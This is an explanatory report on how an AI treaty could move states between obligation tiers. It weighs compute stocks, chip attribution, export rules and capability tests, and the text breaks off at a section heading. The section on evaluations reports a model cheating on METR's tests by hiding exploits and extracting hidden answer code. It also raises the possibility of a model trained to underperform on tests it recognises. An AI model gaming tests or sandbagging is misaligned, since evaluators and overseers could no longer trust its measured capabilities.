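# Automatic reclassification of states between obligation tiers in an AI treaty

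## What automatic reclassification is and what has been proposed for AI

Automatic reclassification is a treaty rule that moves a state from one set of duties to another when data about that state meet criteria the parties fixed in advance. Treaties with such a rule sort their members into tiers, which are classes of states that carry the same duties. A move between tiers is a reclassification, and a move up is usually called graduation. The rule is automatic in the sense that governments do not meet to decide whether a particular state should move in a given year. People still count, check the count and listen to objections.

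For artificial intelligence, most drafters choose to measure computing power, or compute, which takes two forms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. A national compute stock is the total AI computing capacity attributed to a state at a given time. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would give the same processing speed. An indicator is a measured quantity that places a state in a tier, and a threshold is the value at which that placement changes.

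### Unequal duties, and the trouble with a list

The case for unequal duties starts from the uneven distribution of computing capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, puts 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers in the countries of the Global North and less than 1% in Africa. A resident inspection team in a country with no large data centre would cost money and find nothing. The report also cites a United Nations count in which 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and its contributors object that it is unfair for developing countries to carry heavy compliance burdens under rules they hardly influence.

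A sensible treaty would still place light duties on the weaker states in its bottom tier. The same contributors warn that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt to dangerous AI development must reach every country to work at all.

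The simplest way to write tiers into a treaty is to name the states in each. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes close to this by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested devices since, but the class has not grown. The drafters wanted it frozen because membership carried a privilege they meant to keep scarce. In an AI treaty the top tier would carry burdens, and a frozen list would exempt states that reached frontier capacity later.

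Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years", if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement. These are rough figures from people who want a global halt, but if they are even roughly right, a list that names two states would go out of date in about the time it takes to negotiate a replacement. The World Internet Conference likewise says that multilateral rule-making takes years, while AI systems change by the month or even the week. The number of states that matter may also rise without anyone buying more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute a dangerous capability requires may fall over time, which would leave more actors with enough of it.

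### Three ways to move a state

If a country outside the top tier doubles its stock in a year and overtakes a country inside it, the parties could amend the list. They would have to negotiate a text, adopt it and wait for ratifications. An amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, and the country that should move up has the most reason to refuse.

Members could instead vote on a state's tier. A vote is quicker, and it lets members consider things that a number misses, such as whether most of a country's data centres serve customers abroad. It also invites political bargaining. Allies will shield a friend, rivals will push for a burden they'd never accept themselves, and countries near the threshold will lobby. The agreement that Scher and colleagues sketch uses roughly this sort of procedure for its governing body. The United States and China are the first members of an Executive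 Council, which can add other states "as appropriate and necessary". Membership is therefore a matter of judgement rather than data, though it determines a state's role in decision-making rather than its obligations.

The parties could instead agree on a rule that classifies states using data. They would then bargain only once, when drafting the rule, and at least some of them wouldn't know which side of the threshold they will be on in five years. Afterwards, a state can predict its own classification. The pressure shifts to the measurement, since a government that can no longer win a vote may still be able to undercount its chips. The rule also can't account for anything it doesn't measure. Drafters can restore some judgement by making the result a rebuttable presumption, a classification that stands unless the state proves that it should not apply.

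### The steps of a rule

This report uses an invented treaty with three tiers as its example throughout. States in the bottom tier declare their large data centres, states in the middle tier also accept a yearly audit, and states in the top tier host resident inspectors and submit their largest training runs for approval. A state enters the top tier when its national stock reaches 1 million H100-equivalents.

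A million H100s would cost about $31 billion, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw about a gigawatt. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, without naming the companies that own them. Whether those chips put China over the threshold depends partly on their speed. If they average less than about 89% of an H100's speed, they add up to less than a million H100-equivalents.

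The rule itself runs through nine steps. The numbers for State A are made up.

1. Measure. State A declares its chips and data centres every quarter, and inspectors compare the declaration with sales records and satellite images. The stock comes to 0.93, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08 million H100-equivalents in four successive quarters.
2. Certify. A body that the treaty names checks each figure and formally declares it valid for classification. Until then the figure has no legal effect.
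3. Smooth. The body averages the certified figures over a fixed past period, the averaging window, so that one odd quarter cannot move a state. The average for State A is 1.02 million.
4. Compare. The body sets the average against the threshold. Nobody has any discretion here: 1.02 million is above 1 million.
5. Notify. The treaty's secretariat sends the result and the data behind it to State A and the other parties.
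6. Contest. State A has a set time in which to show that the figure is wrong, or that crossing the line should not count in its case.
7. Reclassify. If State A lets the time run out or loses its challenge, it changes tier on a date that follows from the treaty text.
8. Phase in the duties. A grace period separates the change of tier from the date on which the new duties bind, because resident inspectors need premises and a legal right of entry.
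9. Review. The parties check at intervals whether State A still belongs in the tier, and whether the threshold still picks out the states they had in mind.

State A's stock was above the threshold in the second quarter, but the average passed it only when the fourth quarter was included. Half a year therefore passes before the secretariat sends a letter, and the challenge and the grace period add further delay. The basic tension in the design is that almost every step that protects a state from a mistaken reclassification also delays a correct one, even though the rule was needed because capability shifts within months.

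A treaty can also let a state challenge its reclassification either before or after the change of tier takes effect. If the challenge comes first, a state with a valid objection is never wrongly burdened, but a state without one can delay its new obligations by arguing. If the change takes effect first, a challenge can't delay it, but a state with a valid objection carries the wrong obligations until its challenge succeeds.

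### What the AI proposals classify

People have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, and the drafts contain many thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft under which each party would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP of training compute and regulate those above 10^21. A yearly conference would review the ban threshold. Every party would have the same duties. States would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, which is close to the data needed to calculate a country's total compute. However, the reports would be used to detect forbidden training and would not affect how a state is classified.

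Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and they would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The parties could change the training thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. Here too, the thresholds classify training runs and chip clusters rather than states.

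Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one. Four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other three that set figures, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training compute: licence or monitoring above | Training compute: ban above | Processing speed: licence or monitoring above | Processing speed: ban above |
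|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand, so there is no agreed number to use in a rule for states. More importantly, none of these figures measures a state. Crossing one changes what a developer or facility operator may do, but it does not move a country to another tier.

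That absence is only weak evidence, because Koopmanschap and Barten picked proposals with detailed verification or enforcement measures and left out those that discuss institutional design, where a rule for moving states between tiers would most likely appear.

The World Internet Conference report comes closest to classifying states. It recommends "a differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" based on each country's level of development, technological capacity and governance foundation. The leading developers of the technology would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, meaning those at or near the best performance yet reached. This is the idea of tiers, with three possible indicators, but the report gives no figures for the indicators and no procedure for a country whose capacity changes. It also mixes two purposes, because a low level of development is a reason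 to help a country and high technological capacity is a reason to monitor it, and the same country can have both.

The drafts that set numerical thresholds use them to classify activities, and the report that would classify states gives no numbers. I think classifying activities works for duties that fall on developers. A threshold on training runs already sorts countries in practice, since a country where nobody trains large models has little to regulate. It also avoids having to decide which country chips belong to, because a run on chips rented abroad is still the same run. Activity thresholds work less well for duties that only a government can carry out, such as admitting inspectors, paying for a verification agency or controlling chip exports. These duties aren't tied to any particular training run, and they are the ones for which it makes sense to classify states. A stock of chips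 also builds up over years, in large buildings, before anyone starts a run that would cross a training threshold.

### Where negotiations stand

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its measures vary with the severity and probability of harm, and it does not divide states into tiers.

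A treaty with a top tier would need to include the United States and China, which have only begun to discuss AI. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a further round of dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The channel's terms are still unsettled. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. A rule that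 moves states between tiers would need to be defined in far more detail.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

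UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next round. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) three days before that date, wanted them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both agendas are about models and the companies that make them. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

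## Measuring a state by its computing power

A treaty that classifies states by computing power needs one figure per country, and drafters could use at least four: the country's total compute stock, its largest single cluster of chips, the largest training run carried out there, or the electrical power of its AI data centres. A country without chips scores zero on all four, but the choice of measure can change how the others rank.

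### Adding up different chips

To calculate a national compute stock, a treaty body needs the number of chips of each model and a conversion ratio for each model:

stock in H100-equivalents = (chips of model 1 × ratio 1) + (chips of model 2 × ratio 2) + …

The ratio is the chip's speed divided by the speed of an H100. Epoch AI takes both speeds from the chips' highest rated performance on 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits. Newer chips count as more than one H100, and older, weaker chips count as less. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* converts to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it depends more on slower chips.

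The ratio itself depends on the precision at which the treaty measures a chip's speed, such as 16-bit or 8-bit. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Suppose another chip matches it at 16 bits but is no faster at 8 bits. That chip counts as one H100 at 16 bits and half an H100 at 8 bits. A country with 1.5 million of these chips would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s at 16 bits, which is above the example treaty's threshold of 1 million, but only 750,000 at 8 bits, which is below it.

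Peak speed also leaves out memory. During inference (running a trained model) on a long request, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters and the earlier text from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also counts memory and the communication between chips. The index is based on a workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this index, one Nvidia GB300 counts as eight of the older H200s, although its lead in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

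The choice of measure also changes the growth rate. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak 8-bit speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1). The difference could decide a country's tier. A hypothetical country with 300,000 H100s and 250,000 newer chips would have 925,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold, if each newer chip counted as 2.5 H100s, but 2.3 million if each counted as 8.

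The inference index is closer to what people now use many chips for, but it relies on a modelled workload and ignores differences in software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. Peak speed is a cruder measure, but manufacturers publish it and nobody has to agree on a typical request. Peak speed is probably the better choice for a treaty, provided the parties write the ratios into an annex before anyone knows which country will benefit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) similarly proposes that companies publish their conversion ratios with their compute figures.

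A country's chip stock indicates how much AI it could train and run in total, but not how people use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Two countries with equal stocks might therefore pose quite different risks if one uses its chips to recommend videos and the other to train frontier models.

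### From chips to a training run

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chips then correspond to its speed. To get from one to the other, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, by the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice (the utilization), and by the time in seconds. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization for 100 days:

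100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This calculation is illustrative and uses the 16-bit speed. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would double the total. The run is also large by the standards of existing rules. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same 100,000 chips would pass the strictest limit in the AI treaty proposals, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours, and the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, in a little under 300 days.

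The example treaty's threshold looks high in this light. A country with 300,000 H100s, less than a third of what the top tier requires, could violate even the loosest ban in 100 days if one developer had all of them. Drafters who mainly fear a single dangerous training run would need either a much lower threshold for chip stocks or a different indicator.

One such indicator is the size of the largest training run, meaning the most operations, in FLOP, that anyone in the country has used to train one model. The data come from the developer, who knows how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons for using training compute as a trigger for regulating models. It is essential for training, anyone can quantify it, developers can estimate it beforehand, and regulators can verify it afterwards. It also corresponds to performance, although performance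 occasionally leaps unexpectedly.

The measure can jump in a single step, which is a bigger problem for classifying states than for classifying models. A country might host no large training run for years and then host one that is fifty times the threshold. If inspectors gain a right of entry only after the state has changed tier, they would arrive when the model already exists. The measure would also put very few countries in the top tier. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute.

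The largest single cluster gives earlier warning. It is the most AI computing power that a country has in one place, connected well enough for all the chips to work on the same model, and is also measured in H100-equivalents. Its size limits the training run that a developer could start there next month. A treaty body would need to inventory only the biggest sites, which are also the hardest to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts. China looks weak by this measure. It has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

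A government can stay below a cluster threshold by building two sites instead of one, and developers can link sites for a single, somewhat slower run. Liang reports that the largest sites, more than 60 of them including some under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so a rule based only on the largest sites would leave out most of the chips.

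### Electrical power

Data-centre power is the electricity that a country's AI data centres can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. Outsiders can estimate it from grid connections, building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, without knowing which chips are inside. This is valuable for a treaty between rivals, because governments and companies keep their chip inventories secret.

To convert power into computing, drafters need to know how much electricity each H100-equivalent takes. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is about 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts, work out at about 1.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a little over 10 gigawatts for the world's stock, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. A gigawatt could therefore mean anything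 from 900,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, a state would also be able to run more computing while staying under a fixed power threshold.

Power can also mislead because a data centre may have a connection far larger than it uses, or may mainly host ordinary websites. Counting buildings would be even worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, but the 60 or so largest sites hold so much of the world's AI compute that a typical one adds little. Power probably works best as a check on a declared stock. If a country declares 400,000 H100-equivalents and its AI data centres draw 2 gigawatts, somebody should ask why they use so much more power than that stock would need.

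### Whose chips are they?

Each of these indicators depends on attributing chips to countries. Suppose a company from State A owns 200,000 H100-equivalents, keeps them in a data centre in State B and rents them all to a developer in State C. Suppose each country also has 900,000 others whose attribution is undisputed. If the treaty attributes chips by location, State B has 1.1 million and enters the top tier. If it attributes them by ownership, State A enters instead, and if by use, State C does.

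Dividing the chips equally among the three states doesn't help, because each would be credited with about 967,000 and remain below the threshold. Poleg uses an equal split in his chart of training compute for models with developers in several countries, which avoids counting a model twice. Counting the chips in full for every state involved would move all three up, but the national totals would then add up to more chips than exist.

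One advantage of attributing chips to the state where they are located is that only that state can let an inspector into the building. Customs records also provide some evidence of which country chips went to, although finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier chips to an owner but has located the facilities that house only 15%. However, a government could stay in a low tier under this rule by encouraging its companies to build abroad.

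Ownership is easier to trace than location and makes it clearer who is responsible, since a state can regulate a company headquartered on its territory. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so counting by ownership would assign at least that share to the United States. Counting by location would assign it about 72%, according to Epoch AI's estimate of where compute has gone since 2022. The choice hardly affects the American total, but it matters much more for countries that host foreign-owned data centres. If compute is counted by location, they might carry the heaviest duties for chips their own developers never use.

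Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found this split between headquarters and territory across the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. For Vietnam, companies headquartered there are linked to one position, and activity on its territory accounts for four. They warn that neither kind of link alone establishes government control.

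Use is the most relevant measure for a treaty, because the developer in State C ends up with the model, but it is also the hardest to observe. A rental contract can change hands in a week, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, while a large part of Google's own chips isn't available to its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Counting by use makes a large difference for China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds, as reported in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* likewise puts remote access at roughly a fifth of China's supply. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, and it attributes the lower figure to a new model of Chinese compute.

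The United States began to regulate compute by use in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. A customer's nationality is determined by its ultimate parent company, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Officials treat a data centre as a possible violator if its operator won't answer questions about its customers. The rule covers only data centres abroad, so for now it doesn't apply to a Chinese firm that rents compute in Virginia. A treaty that attributed compute by use would need similar tests, and all its parties would have to apply them to their own companies.

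For the example treaty, location seems the right basis for the duty to host inspectors, since only the state where the chips are located can host them. The duty to submit training runs for approval should instead fall on the developer's state. State C could then stay in a lower tier and still have to report large runs on rented chips.

### How AI compute is spread among countries

The earlier baseline comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which studied large AI clusters and their owners. Later estimates use shipments instead and cover different things.

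| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | performance of known GPU clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | compute acquired since 2022, from customs and domestic production data | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 only | newly acquired compute | 78% | not given |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | compute China can use, including smuggled and rented chips | not given | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

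The figures for May 2025 and those in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%, because one set counts known clusters and the other counts shipments, and the two counts can differ even on the same day. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

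Customs records also contain errors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the difference between those two figures is larger than the example treaty's threshold.

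Even so, the uncertainty wouldn't affect China's tier. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, or about 1.3 million without smuggling. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to the 1.3 million gives a range of 1.6 to 2.9 million, well above the threshold. An error of the same size would decide the tier of a country near the threshold, and there may be several such countries. If 12 million H100-equivalents are 27% of the world's stock, the total is about 44 million, and the 18% outside the United States and China is about 8 million. At most about eight other countries could then be over the threshold, and the published shares don't identify them. The data are also incomplete, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only the five largest chip designers.

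### Countries and chips in American export rules

American export controls are the nearest thing to a working system that treats countries differently by their access to chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers and exempted close allies from most restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). A country's tier depended on its relations with the United States, so doubling its stock of chips would not by itself have moved it to another tier. The Trump administration rescinded the rule.

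A replacement that officials discussed in early 2026 did set numerical thresholds. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express based on a leaked document, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a licence unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that prevents the chips from joining a larger cluster. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could bring visits from export control officials, and for exports of 200,000 or more, the United States might ask for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

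These steps apply to an installation, a firm's purchase or an export, not to the number of chips a country already has. If officials judged each export separately, a country could import ten batches of 150,000 chips, 1.5 million in total, without reaching the last step. A treaty could borrow one feature of the draft, that the duties on governments grow with the number of chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

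The November 2026 rule names countries again. Besides the test for Chinese customers, it requires licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, to stop chips from reaching China through them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports their shipments monthly. The rule thus combines location, ownership and use, which is workable for a government that writes and interprets its own regulations. A treaty body would need to settle which of the three determines a state's tier.

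### How far inputs can be trusted

The best argument for measuring inputs is that an input threshold can move a state to a higher tier before a dangerous model exists, which a test of finished models can't do. This is possible because a country acquires its chips before anyone trains a model on them. Chips are also countable, so a dispute about their number has a correct answer in principle, even if one side is hiding it. They come from very few factories, and almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

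However, computing power is only loosely linked to capability, and the link weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares parameters rather than training compute and covers only some benchmarks. Pistillo and colleagues accept the general point about efficiency and conclude that a training compute threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny. For states, this supports treating the result of a compute measurement as a rebuttable presumption.

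A second difficulty is that some models perform better when they compute for longer while answering a question. A threshold on the size of training runs doesn't count this inference-time computing. A measure of a state's total stock of chips includes the hardware used for it, but if the measure is based on peak speed, it undervalues the chips best suited to inference. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026, but 73% of its estimated inference capacity.

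An input rule works least well for countries that obtain their models from abroad. They can download a published model, steal one, or train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, and it names distillation as a key reason. A compute threshold would miss much of what a country gains this way. It would still reflect how widely the country can use such a model, since every copy it runs, including those doing the work of hackers or researchers, needs chips.

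## Measuring a state by what its AI models can do

A capability indicator measures a country's AI models instead of its hardware, so it would register what the country gains by downloading or distilling a foreign model. Testers give each model tasks and score the results. The simplest way to combine the scores into one figure for the country is to take the highest. That figure ignores quantity, so a state that runs one copy of a model would score the same as a state that runs a million.

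### How testers arrive at a score

The broadest candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. By mid-2026 Epoch AI calculated it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they assume that

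expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model that is one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can rank two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests.

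Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model that met a treaty threshold of 160 would therefore beat GPT-5 by at least half the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without showing what it can do. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Drafters would have to freeze one version of the index or define the threshold by naming reference models.

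Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A country whose model is good only at breaking into computer networks might therefore stay in the treaty's bottom tier, even though the model is dangerous.

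A time horizon is easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

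GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a treaty set a threshold of 12 hours, a model that reached it would succeed about half the time at software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so drafters should not treat equal multiples as equal steps.

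The third kind of indicator is a pass-or-fail test for a dangerous ability. Testers might build an isolated copy of a company's network, tell the model to reach a particular server, and record whether it gets there. A pass is easy to interpret because the model has done, at least in simulation, what the treaty is meant to guard against.

Even so, someone has to define a pass. Suppose a model reaches the server in one run out of ten on average. In a test of ten runs, it has a 65% chance of passing if one success is enough, but it passes only about once in 600 tests if it needs five. A fail is also weaker evidence than a pass, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, or the model may have refused to help with hacking. A treaty body would need access to a version that doesn't refuse.

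### One model, several results

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its draft submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

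| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Hypothetical 12-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | above |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. An automatic rule needs a single number, so it can't rely on this kind of expert judgment.

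A treaty would therefore have to fix the scoring rule before anyone runs the test. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does the assigned work, but less sense for a treaty concerned with hacking, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a relevant skill. The parties would also need to fix the wording of the tasks, since METR believes prompts and instructions influence how often models cheat. Even under the standard method, the confidence interval runs from well below 12 hours to well above it. Using the lower end would give states the benefit of the doubt, while using the upper end could move a state up a tier on weak evidence.

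The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in these times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's method thus seems better at showing how fast models improve than at showing whether a particular model is above or below a threshold, and classification requires the latter.

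The choice of harness can affect a model's result as much as the scoring method. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it information and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI began to release the model, reports two scores. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, under which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had reported a similar effect in July 2026.

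If the treaty's threshold were 80%, Astra would fall above or below it depending on the harness. The harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize prefers that harness for comparing developers because it gives everyone the same minimal interface. For a treaty about danger, the highest score under any harness a capable user could build is probably more relevant, because someone misusing a model doesn't have to use the minimal one.

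Developers now want high scores, but under a treaty, a government that wants to avoid resident inspectors would want low ones. Astra scored only 17.5% with the Standard harness and a low setting for reasoning effort, so a state that could choose the settings could make a leading model look weak without falsifying anything. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests it recognises. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, although it did not report that Sol underperformed on purpose.

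### Tests that wear out

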